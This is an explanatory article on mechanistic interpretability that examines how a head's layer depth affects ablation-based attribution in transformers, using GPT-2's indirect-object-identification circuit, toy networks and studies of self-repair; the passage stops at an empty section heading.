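# How Layer Depth Affects the Reliability of Attributing Model Behaviour to Single Attention Heads

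## What it means to credit an output to one attention head

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every possible next token. Part of that computation happens in attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention layer and move information from one token's position to another's. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, few enough for researchers to study them one at a time.

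Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer such networks, and much of their work consists of crediting a behaviour to particular heads. They usually test this by ablation, which means removing one head, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. But removing a head also changes the inputs to everything the model computes after it. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has eleven more layers after it, while a head in the last layer has almost nothing after it, so the same measurement can mean different things at different depths.

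### How a head's output reaches the scores

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in the terms that later work relies on. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, which encodes the token and its position, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. No layer overwrites the stream, so a later component can cancel an earlier one's output only by adding the opposite vector.

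An attention head first compares a query vector, computed from the residual stream at the current position, with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. A head "attends to" a token when that token gets a large weight. The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors from the same positions, giving a result vector $z_h$. Finally, it multiplies $z_h$ by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream.

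Most code carries out the last step for all heads of a layer at once, stacking the twelve results and multiplying the stack by a single output projection $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues split $W_O$ into one block per head and showed that this comes to the same thing as twelve separate additions:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} z_1 \\ \vdots \\ z_{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^h z_h$$

Each head has its own output vector, $a_h = W_O^h z_h$, and removing a head means replacing that vector in the sum over heads. The replacement has to happen before the sum, because each channel of the finished attention output mixes all the heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes the error of zeroing channels in the finished output instead.

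After each attention layer in GPT-2 comes an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron), which passes the stream at each position through a non-linear function and adds the result back. At the end, then, the residual stream at any position of GPT-2 small is a sum of 157 vectors, constant bias terms aside: the embedding $e$, 144 head outputs $a_h$ and 12 MLP outputs $m_j$. Final normalization divides this sum by a scale $\sigma$, which is proportional to the size of the stream. The model then projects the result onto one direction per vocabulary token. The score of token $t$, called its logit, is

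$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\; w_t \cdot \Big( e + \sum_h a_h + \sum_j m_j \Big)$$

where $w_t$ is the output direction of token $t$, with the fixed linear parts of the normalization folded in and a constant left out.

The formula is purely additive when all the vectors and $\sigma$ are held fixed, but the vectors depend on one another. A head in layer 10 computes $a_h$ from a stream that already contains the output of every head in layers 0 to 9. The scale $\sigma$ also depends on the whole sum, so removing one vector slightly rescales the contributions of all the others.

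### The running example: indirect object identification

Much of the evidence about single heads goes back to one task in GPT-2 small, called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They generated the prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names.

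The main measure is the logit difference, the score of the correct name minus the score of the wrong one, here $\ell_{\text{Mary}} - \ell_{\text{John}}$. Anything that raises both scores by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Over more than 100,000 prompts, the mean difference was 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

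Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads. The main groups of heads follow one another roughly in order of depth. A head's name gives its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from 0, so head 9.6 is in the tenth of the twelve layers.

| Group | Heads | What they do on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
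| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", steer the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for the subject) |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
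| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

From the final position, the name mover heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the weights that a name mover applies to whatever it attends to, and projected the result onto the output directions. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

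### Replacing a head's output

The clean score $F(x)$ is the value of the chosen output measure, such as the logit difference, when the intact model runs on prompt $x$. $F(x \mid a_h \leftarrow v)$ is the score after a researcher replaces head $h$'s output with a vector $v$ and lets the model recompute everything that comes later. The common interventions differ only in their choice of $v$.

Zero ablation deletes the output:

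$$v = 0$$

Mean ablation puts in the head's average output over $N$ reference prompts:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_h(x_i)$$

Resample ablation uses the head's output on another prompt $x'$, drawn at random:

$$v = a_h(x')$$

Activation patching uses its output on a contrasting prompt $x_c$, which the researcher builds to differ from $x$ in some known respect:

$$v = a_h(x_c)$$

The choice of $v$ determines what information the ablation removes, and it can change the result. For their mean ablations, Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts that kept the IOI templates but used three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name belongs at a certain place in the sentence, but not which name it is.

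Patching can also isolate one kind of information that heads pass on. Wang and colleagues patched the four S-inhibition heads together, using outputs from prompts in which the first mentions of the two names were swapped. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured the wrong name. "John" was still the repeated name in those prompts, and only its earlier position had changed. They concluded that these heads pass on where the repeated name appeared, and that this matters more than which name it was. Zero ablation could not have separated the effect of the name's position from that of its identity.

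### Total effect, direct effect and direct logit attribution

The total effect of a head is the clean score minus the ablated score:

$$\mathrm{TE}_h = F(x) - F(x \mid a_h \leftarrow v)$$

A positive effect means that the head promoted the output, and a negative effect means that the head suppressed it. Most of the definitions here come from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), which subtract in the opposite order, so their ablation effects have the opposite sign.

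The direct effect is the part that reaches the output through the residual stream alone. To isolate it, a researcher replaces the head's output but holds every later component, and the normalization scale, at the values they had in the clean run:

$$\mathrm{DE}_h = F(x) - F(x \mid a_h \leftarrow v,\ \text{later outputs and } \sigma \text{ fixed})$$

With all of that fixed, the formula for the scores really is a plain sum in which only one term changes. On the IOI task the direct effect therefore reduces to

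$$\mathrm{DE}_h = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}) \cdot (a_h - v)$$

Direct logit attribution drops the replacement value and projects the head's output onto the output directions as it stands:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_h = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}) \cdot a_h$$

The two are identical for zero ablation. They also nearly agree for resample ablation, because a head's output on an unrelated prompt seldom points towards the right answer for the current one. Direct logit attribution is practical because it needs only one clean run, with no intervention, to give a value for every head.

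Measuring only direct effects also misses a good deal of the influence heads have. McGrath and colleagues point out that a component can have a direct effect only at the position where the model makes its prediction, since information crosses between positions only through attention heads. The output of the duplicate token heads at the second "John" therefore has a direct effect of exactly zero on the scores computed at "to", and influences them only through later heads.

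Wang and colleagues use the term "direct effect" more loosely in the IOI work. They found the name movers by path patching, which swaps in a head's output from another prompt and freezes all the other heads, but recomputes the MLP layers and the normalization. Their direct effects therefore include the later MLPs' response to the swap.

The total effect of a helpful head can be smaller than its direct effect, even though removing the head also takes away an input that later components may need. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but whose removal lowers that logit by only 0.2. The 0.3 difference is due to self-repair, in which later components or the normalization scale change in a way that makes up part of the loss.

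### Three questions about one number

Researchers use per-head numbers to try to answer three different questions: how removing the head affects the output, what the head contributes while the model is intact, and what the head computes.

The total effect answers the removal question by definition, at least for the prompts, score and replacement value used, and it is just as valid for a head in layer 0 as for one in layer 11. Anyone who wants to shrink a model by deleting heads needs only this number. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), 70 to 90 percent of heads can be removed without catastrophic failure, even though individual heads have distinct functions. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in models trained for reasoning, explicitly limits itself to the removal question. It treats a large drop after zero ablation as evidence that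 the heads are necessary under complete removal, not as a faithful estimate of their role in the mechanism. That caution seems right, because problems arise when a researcher uses the same drop to answer either of the other questions.

The contribution question concerns the intact model. Direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the logits. That may be most of a name mover's contribution, but it is very little of an S-inhibition head's, because an S-inhibition head works by changing where the name movers attend. The total effect includes indirect routes as well, but it is measured in a run where later components receive a different input and may behave differently. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that do little of this work in the intact model took over. The 5% drop therefore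 understates the contribution of the name movers in the intact model, where they had the strongest positive direct effects of any heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this takeover response to search for backup heads.

There is no settled answer to how much credit a head deserves when other components would fully compensate for its removal. Rushing and Nanda ask whether such a head, if its direct effect is high, is irrelevant or is important but compensated for, and they leave the question open. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the component that produces the effect in the intact model or with those that would replace it. They suggest that the theory of actual causality might help, since it deals with what caused a particular event even when another cause could have produced it. More careful measurement alone will not resolve the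 question, because the total and direct effects can both be measured exactly and still differ.

Answering the computation question means describing the head's function, which researchers often do without ablating anything. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend back to the token that followed the current token last time, and its output must raise that token's score. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, work from the weights. They take the representation of a token such as "Monday" after the first MLP layer, pass it through the head's weights and on to the output directions, and check whether "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. A head counts as a successor head if it passes this test for more than half of the tokens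 they use, which also include numbers, months and letters. The copying test for the name movers is of the same type.

Knowing what a head computes does not establish what it contributes to a particular output. The induction heads in the IOI circuit pass the tests for induction, but Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads use their output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". The task does not require repeating the word that came after it. Inferring a head's computation from its effect on the output is even less reliable. Removing a head could have the same total effect, such as a drop of one logit, whether the head had copied the correct name, passed on the position of the wrong one, or produced an average output that later layers depended on as a constant.

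## Theory: why a head's position in the network should matter

The architecture alone determines how many components come after a head and how changes in their outputs when it is removed can distort a single-head measurement. Experiments are needed to measure how much those outputs change in a trained model.

### Counting what comes after a head

In GPT-2 small and many other transformers, the two sublayers of each layer run one after the other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write this as

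$$x'_l = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(x_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = x'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(x'_l)$$

where $x_l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$. The MLP reads a stream that already contains the output of the heads in its own layer. In a model with $L$ layers, numbered from 1, the sublayers that come after a head in layer $l$ are therefore its own layer's MLP and both sublayers of every later layer:

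$$n = 1 + 2(L - l)$$

Because each of these sublayers only adds to the stream, a change in the head's output can pass through a sublayer or go around it. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) counts the possible paths in image-recognition networks with the same additive structure. Along each path, the signal either enters or skips each module, so $n$ modules give $2^n$ paths. The counts for GPT-2 small are below, with layers numbered from 1. Head names number layers from 0, so head 9.9 is in layer 10.

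| Layer | Example from the IOI circuit | Sublayers after the head | Paths to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Negative name mover 11.10 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | Name mover 10.0 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 | 5 | 32 |
| 8 | S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 | 9 | 512 |
| 6 | Induction head 5.5 | 13 | 8,192 |
| 1 | Duplicate token head 0.1 | 23 | 8,388,608 |

In each row, exactly one path skips every later sublayer, and that path carries the direct effect. A head in the last layer has two paths in total, while a head in the first layer has about 8.4 million.

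These counts are for a single token position, and only attention can carry a head's output from one position to another. Of the 8.4 million paths after a first-layer head, $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ pass through only MLPs or through nothing, so they stay at the position where they start. No attention follows a last-layer head, so its output at earlier positions has zero total effect on the prediction.

The number of later sublayers also depends on how a model arranges its layers. In parallel-block models such as the Pythia family, a layer's attention heads and MLP read the same stream and add their outputs together. The MLP in a head's own layer therefore does not come after the head, which leaves $2(L - l)$ later sublayers. A last-layer head has no later sublayers, so only the final normalization can respond to its removal.

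The number of paths does not measure how much each one carries. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head reads and writes in a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of many hundreds or thousands, so two heads can easily use separate parts and not interact. In one two-layer model, they found that only one first-layer head communicated significantly with the second layer. Veit and colleagues reached a similar view by deleting modules. Removing one module from their 54-module network invalidates half of its paths, but for most modules the deletion made no noticeable difference to accuracy. They also found that in a 110-layer network, most of the training gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers long, although the average path is about 55. If language models are similar, the relevant number of routes from an early head is far below 8.4 million, though it should still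 be larger than for a late head. Researchers continue to build on this view. *On residual network depth* (2025), for example, describes jet expansions, a framework that also breaks a residual network's computation into a sum over its paths.

### Direct effect plus downstream response

The total effect splits exactly into a direct effect and a response. Let $w = w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}$ be the difference between the two output directions. Let $c_j$ be the output of the $j$-th later sublayer at the final position in the clean run, and $c'_j$ its output after the ablation. Let $s'$ and $\sigma'$ be the final stream and the normalization scale after the ablation. Subtracting the ablated score from the clean one gives

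$$\mathrm{TE}_h = \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sigma}\, w \cdot (a_h - v)}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot (c_j - c'_j)}_{\text{later sublayers}} + \underbrace{\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\Big)\, w \cdot s'}_{\text{normalization}}$$

The sum has one term for each sublayer in the table above. McGrath and colleagues call this sum the compensatory effect, with the sign reversed and whole attention layers in place of single heads. Self-repair by later sublayers shows up as negative terms. A sublayer that depended on the head's output to support the correct name has a positive term, which pushes the total effect above the direct effect. Terms of opposite sign can cancel, so the total effect can equal the direct effect even when later sublayers have changed their outputs.

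The identity holds for any ablation, but it does not tell a researcher whether the response would have been half as large if the ablation had removed half as much. For that it helps to treat the response as a function of the head's output. Write $\delta = a_h - v$ for what the ablation removes, and $R$ for the whole score apart from the head's direct term. A Taylor expansion around the clean output then gives

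$$\mathrm{TE}_h = \mathrm{DE}_h + \nabla R \cdot \delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla R$ measures how the rest of the network responds to a very small change in the head's output, and the first-order term scales that response to the full ablation. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how the rate of response changes as more of the head's output is removed. The direct effect is linear in the head's output, so all the curvature comes from the response. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses this curvature term to predict and correct the error of gradient estimates.

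In the first-order term, the path count acquires an exact meaning. Let $J_k$ be the Jacobian of later sublayer $k$, the matrix that gives the change in its output for a small change in the stream it reads. The sublayer passes the original change on and adds its own reaction, so it multiplies the change by $I + J_k$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For two later sublayers, the product is

$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1$$

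The four terms correspond to the four paths, with $I$ as the direct path. With $n$ later sublayers, the product expands into $2^n$ terms. Larger changes do not separate into paths as cleanly, because a nonlinear sublayer responds to the sum of its inputs.

Small reactions in later sublayers can compound, so they can dominate the measured effect of an early head while hardly mattering for a late one. Suppose, unrealistically, that every later sublayer cancels a tenth of any change that reaches it. In GPT-2 small, a last-layer head would then keep 90% of its direct effect, a head in layer 10 would keep $0.9^5$, or 59%, and a first-layer head would keep $0.9^{23}$, or about 9%. If every later sublayer instead amplified the change by a tenth, the first-layer head's total effect would be about nine times its direct effect.

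### Three meanings of "linear"

Researchers call ablation effects linear in at least three senses, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Linearity in dose concerns one head. It means that removing a fraction $t$ of the head's signal produces the same fraction of the total effect:

$$F(x) - F(x \mid a_h \leftarrow a_h - t\delta) = t \cdot \mathrm{TE}_h \qquad \text{for every } t \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

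Additivity concerns two or more heads. It means that the effect of removing heads $g$ and $h$ together equals the sum of their separate effects:

$$\mathrm{TE}_{\{g,h\}} = \mathrm{TE}_g + \mathrm{TE}_h$$

The accuracy of a gradient estimate concerns a shortcut. Attribution patching avoids rerunning the model for every head by computing the gradient of the score once and multiplying it by each head's $\delta$. The estimate is accurate when

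$$\mathrm{DE}_h + \nabla R \cdot \delta \approx \mathrm{TE}_h$$

If the score is linear in dose from the clean output to the replacement value, the gradient estimate is exact, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere. An exact gradient estimate does not imply linearity, because a dose curve can bend one way and then the other and still end at the value that the initial slope predicts. Even if both properties hold perfectly for every head, the heads' effects may not be additive. This matters when interpreting results such as the finding in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) that the contributions of many later components change along nearly straight lines as an earlier signal weakens.

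### A counterweight and a backup

Two toy networks illustrate the differences. Each has one head, which writes 2.0, and one later component. The score is the sum of the two outputs, there is no normalization, and ablation sets an output to zero.

In network (a), the later component is a counterweight that adds −0.4 times the head's output. In the intact network, the head writes 2.0 and the counterweight writes −0.8, so the score is 1.2. Without the head, the counterweight writes zero and the score is zero, so the head's total effect is 1.2. Its direct effect, measured with the counterweight frozen at −0.8, is 2.0. Each unit of head output adds 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 to the score, so the gradient estimate is 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2, which equals the total effect.

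In network (b) the later component is a backup that adds $\max(0,\ 1.5 - \text{head output})$. The backup writes nothing while the head writes 2.0, so the clean score is 2.0. Without the head, the backup writes 1.5, so the total effect is only 0.5. The direct effect is again 2.0. The gradient estimate is also 2.0, four times the true total effect, because the backup still writes nothing after a tiny reduction in the head's output.

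Both networks compensate for the loss of the head, in that the total effect is smaller than the direct effect. But in (a) the compensation is linear, and no mechanism switches on. The counterweight already opposed the head in the intact network, and the ablation ended that opposition. A gap between direct and total effect is therefore not evidence of a dormant mechanism, or even of a nonlinear one.

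Removing the head's output by degrees separates the two networks:

| Share of the head's output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in (a), counterweight | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Score in (b), backup | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In (b) the whole loss happens in the first quarter, and from then on the backup replaces everything the head loses. The measured effect therefore depends heavily on the replacement value. If the mean were 1.5, mean ablation would give a direct and a total effect of 0.5 each, with no sign of a backup. In (a) the total effect is 60% of the direct effect whatever the replacement value. A gradient estimate also depends on where it is computed. At the ablated end of (b), the backup offsets every change in the head, so the slope and the estimate are both zero.

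McGrath and colleagues used more extreme versions of these two designs. In their "erasure" function, the later component subtracts everything the earlier one wrote, so the output is always zero. In their "self-repair" function, the later component supplies the full missing value whenever the earlier one departs from its normal value. Ablating the earlier component to zero leaves the output unchanged in both cases, at zero with erasure and at its full value with self-repair.

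In five of the seven model families that Patrawala and colleagues studied, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output, most clearly in the first two-thirds of the network. When they scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down, the next layer's opposition rose and fell almost in proportion. They also computed Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B. For the strongest directions in the earlier layer's output, the next layer's response clustered around −1, which cancels a direction completely, with a smaller cluster around +0.5, which reinforces it.

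The counterweight analogy has limits, because when Patrawala and colleagues completely removed the earlier layer's contribution, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing contribution, most strongly in early layers. A pure counterweight would have written nothing, so these layers also behaved somewhat like a backup. Removing a whole layer's contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and they caution that this reaction may be a separate mechanism. They did not find the opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, so that opposition cannot explain what happens in the IOI circuit.

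### Removing both components

The toy networks also illustrate whether ablation effects are additive. Ablating the counterweight in (a) raises the score from 1.2 to 2.0, an effect of −0.8. Ablating the backup in (b) changes nothing, because its output was already zero. Ablating both components reduces the score to zero in either network.

| | (a) Counterweight | (b) Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 1.2 | 2.0 |
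| Direct effect of the head | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gradient estimate for the head | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Total effect of the head | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Total effect of the later component | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Sum of the two total effects | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Effect of ablating both together | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The failure in (b) is the less surprising one. While the head is intact, the backup has no output, gradient or ablation effect, just like a component that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on such measurements of the intact model can distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

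Network (a) is more instructive because additivity fails there even though every response is linear. It fails because the head feeds the counterweight. The indirect path, which contributes −0.8, runs through both components, so ablating either one cuts it. The sum of the separate effects therefore counts this path twice and falls 0.8 short of the effect of ablating both components together, which counts it once.

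The effect attributed to the head also depends on the order of removal. If a researcher removes the head first, its effect is 1.2 and the counterweight then has an effect of zero. If the researcher removes the counterweight first, it has an effect of −0.8 and the head then has an effect of 2.0. The total is 1.2 in both cases. A single-head ablation always measures the head's effect with every other component in place, and for an early head, many of those components receive its output.

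The sign of the error depends on whether the later component opposes the head's signal or relays it. If the component had added 0.4 times the head's output, the clean score would be 2.8, the separate effects would be 2.8 and 0.8, and the joint effect would be 2.8, less than the sum of the separate effects. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found this pattern in GPT-2 small when they patched pairs of heads on the IOI task. Each pair combined an S-inhibition head with one of the duplicate token, previous token or induction heads that supply it with information. In all 36 pairs, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. This is the direction expected from shared paths, but they may not be the whole explanation, because the real heads communicate through attention, which is not linear.

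### Heads in the same layer

Heads in the same layer receive the same input, and none receives another's output, so no path runs through two of them and adding their effects counts no path twice. If everything after that layer responded linearly, including the normalization, their individual effects would add up exactly to their combined effect.

Only later nonlinearity can break additivity for such heads. To second order, the error comes from the part of the Hessian that links the two:

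$$\mathrm{TE}_{\{g,h\}} - \mathrm{TE}_g - \mathrm{TE}_h \approx -\,\delta_g^{\top} H_{gh}\, \delta_h$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues extend this kind of accounting to sets of any size.

The softmax function, which computes the attention weights, shares out a fixed total, so when one position loses weight, the others gain it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes what happens when two heavily weighted positions carry nearly the same information. Suppose a later head gives weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 0.98. If the first position loses its weight, the second gains nearly all of it and the output is still 0.96. If the first two positions both lose their weight, the third gains all of it and the output is zero. If two heads in an earlier layer each supply the cue that draws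 attention to a different one of the first two positions, ablating either head lowers the output by 0.02, while ablating both lowers it by 0.98.

Two heads' separate effects can also add up to more than their joint effect. For example, a later head might multiply an attention weight of 0.5 by a value of 4 to give an output of 2.0, with two earlier heads each controlling one factor. If each factor falls in proportion to the signal from its own head, then each head's effect is linear in dose and each gradient estimate is exactly 2.0. But removing both heads also lowers the output by 2.0, half of the 4.0 that the separate effects suggest. Single-head tests would not reveal this interaction, even if their results were perfect.

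Whether such interactions occur depends on the trained weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that translates simple programs into transformer weights and gives every program variable its own part of the residual stream. They measured how much a component's effect depended on activations in the rest of the model, and in 99 of the programs this dependence was essentially zero throughout. These models have the residual structure of a trained transformer, but their components mostly do not interact in this way.

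GPT-2 small, by contrast, responds nonlinearly even near its output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired 1,000 IOI prompts with versions that used three unrelated names, and swapped the output of name mover 9.9 between the two. Putting the head's output from the IOI prompt into the run on unrelated names raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average, while the reverse swap lowered it by only 0.294. Both interventions exchange the same two vectors, so the two effects would be equal in size if the rest of the network responded linearly. Only five sublayers follow head 9.9, yet its measured effect changes almost ninefold depending on the other components' activations.

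## Evidence from comparing direct and total effects layer by layer

The gap between a head's direct and total effects is the net response of all later components. Researchers can compute both effects for every component of a trained model and see how the gap changes with depth. McGrath and colleagues did this for whole attention layers, and Rushing and Nanda did it for single heads.

### Whole attention layers on factual prompts

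The first such depth profile comes from a Chinchilla-family language model with 32 layers and 7 billion parameters. McGrath and colleagues ran it on 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a set of factual statements. A typical prompt names the baseball player Honus Wagner and continues "professionally plays the sport of". They measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest, relative to the average logit over the whole vocabulary, rather than comparing a right answer with a wrong one.

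These ablations were of whole attention layers, not single heads. Each one replaced the combined output of all the heads in a layer, at the final token position only, with that layer's output on another prompt. Because results varied a good deal between replacements, the effects were averaged over 15 replacement prompts.

McGrath and colleagues expected a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, but for most layers and most prompts it was smaller. The two measures also correlated poorly except in late layers.

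To find out why, they recorded the direct effect of every layer in the clean run, then again after ablating one attention layer. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 promote the answer more strongly. The other attention layers hardly changed, but several later MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's score now lowered it by less. The Hydra effect is named for the increase in layer 20, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Wang and colleagues had suggested that the backup heads in GPT-2 small might come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so a model can develop this behaviour without it.

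To extend this beyond a few examples, they computed the compensatory effect for every layer on every prompt. This is the sum of the changes in the direct effects of all later attention and MLP layers, including the MLP in the ablated layer itself. When the ablated layer had been promoting the answer, a positive value means that later layers made up for part of the loss. For each attention layer, they then fitted a straight line relating the compensatory effect to the layer's direct effect across the prompts.

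| Position of the ablated attention layer | Direct effect | Total effect | Relation between direct and compensatory effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Almost none | Large | Weak |
| Intermediate to late | Substantial | Much smaller than the direct effect | Strong, with a peak at layer 23, where the line explains 92% of the variance |
| Very late | Substantial | Close to the direct effect | Weak, because few layers remain to respond |

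Compensation was only partial at every layer past layer 13, where the fitted slope stayed below one. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the loss, which is enough to change how layers rank by total effect. A layer that directly adds 1.0 to the answer's logit would have a total effect of about 0.3, and would rank below a layer that adds only 0.4 but gets no compensation.

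### What the 92% measures

The 92% measures how predictable the compensation is from prompt to prompt, while the slope of the line measures how large it is. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of every loss, the line would still explain 100% of the variance.

Later layers must have responded strongly to ablations of early attention layers, despite the weak relation found there. Early attention layers had almost no direct effect on any prompt, so nearly all of their large total effect has to come from changes in later components. Most of that change added to the loss instead of offsetting it. The near-zero direct effects also left the regression with almost no variation to work with, which made a weak fit likely however strongly later layers responded. The peak at layer 23 therefore marks where the repair of direct effects is most predictable, and the overall response to an ablation may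 well be larger for early layers.

McGrath and colleagues call these effects approximately linear, meaning that on prompts where a layer contributes twice as much, later layers compensate about twice as much. Each point on the line is a complete ablation on a different prompt, so the line doesn't show what a partial ablation would do. Their own toy self-repair function would give a perfectly straight line, because its compensation would equal the direct effect on every prompt. Yet within any one prompt, that compensation would jump from zero to its full size at the smallest disturbance. A counterweight would also give a straight line across prompts. The result at layer 23 therefore fits either mechanism, and researchers need the experiments that remove a signal gradually to tell them apart.

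Two features of the design limit what the study implies about single heads. The ablations changed only the final position, so the total effects measured for early layers leave out much of what their heads do, such as the duplicate token heads' marking of the second "John" at an earlier position. A layer's effect is also the net effect of all its heads. In the IOI circuit, name mover 10.0 and negative name mover 10.7 are in the same layer but push the correct name's score in opposite directions, so the effect of removing the whole layer would not describe either head.

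### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether the pattern holds for single heads and for text that nobody selected for a task. Their text came from The Pile, the collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They used 1 million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for others, such as Llama-7B. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, and measured how the logit of the correct next token changed. Their measure of self-repair is the gap between the head's two effects on that logit:

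$$\text{self-repair} = \mathrm{DE}_h - \mathrm{TE}_h$$

The value can be negative. If a head directly promotes the correct token and removing it lowers that token's logit by more than the head's direct contribution, later components must be contributing less to the logit without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair.

For many heads in Pythia-1B, removing the head reduced the model's performance by less than the head's direct effect, averaged over the whole million tokens. This was true even in the last layer, where Pythia's parallel blocks mean that only the final normalization can change in response to the removal.

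A typical head has a noticeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so averaging over all tokens hides most of what it does. Rushing and Nanda therefore selected the 2% of tokens on which each head had the highest direct effect, or 20,000 out of a million. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers of the models showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between heads, even within the same layer.

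The formula makes it likely that breakage occurs in early layers and repair in late ones, since a head with almost no direct effect gets a negative value whenever its removal does any harm. But Rushing and Nanda set breakage aside and did not study how it varies with depth. The better evidence for breakage in early layers is the large total effects that McGrath and colleagues found, though those effects are for whole layers, not single heads.

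The 2% filter also affects the profile because it selects tokens on which a head strongly promotes the right answer, and other components are probably promoting the same answer there. Rushing and Nanda point out that this exaggerates the part of self-repair that comes from final normalization, so the filtered values are probably higher than a typical token would give. If an early head passes information to later heads, the filter may also miss the tokens where that head matters most.

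Compensation varied far more across individual tokens than the averages suggest. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. For heads 20.6 and 22.11, later components compensated on average, but the amount on single tokens ranged from very little to more than the head's direct effect. Where it exceeded the direct effect, removing the head improved the model's prediction. For heads 20.14 and 23.1, the direct effect did not predict the effect of ablation. Head 20.14 has sizeable direct effects, so later components may compensate for its removal almost completely.

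They were surprised that smaller ablations did not give cleaner results than removing whole layers. No relation found for single heads is as tight as the one at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model. Some of that difference probably comes from the experimental designs, since McGrath and colleagues used one kind of prompt and averaged over 15 replacements, both of which reduce scatter.

The 70% figure also has no equivalent for individual heads. Dividing self-repair by a direct effect close to zero gives enormous percentages that dominate any average. Rushing and Nanda explicitly reject the idea that later components restore a fixed 70% of every late head's direct effect. Researchers therefore cannot correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a factor for the head's layer.

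They are less worried about searches for circuits, which only have to separate important heads from unimportant ones. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so searches would still find them even if their measured effects were greatly reduced. But searches could miss borderline heads. If repair is stronger in late layers, a single cut-off for the whole model will also be more likely to exclude a late head than an early one that contributes just as much.

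### When direct logit attribution agrees with ablation

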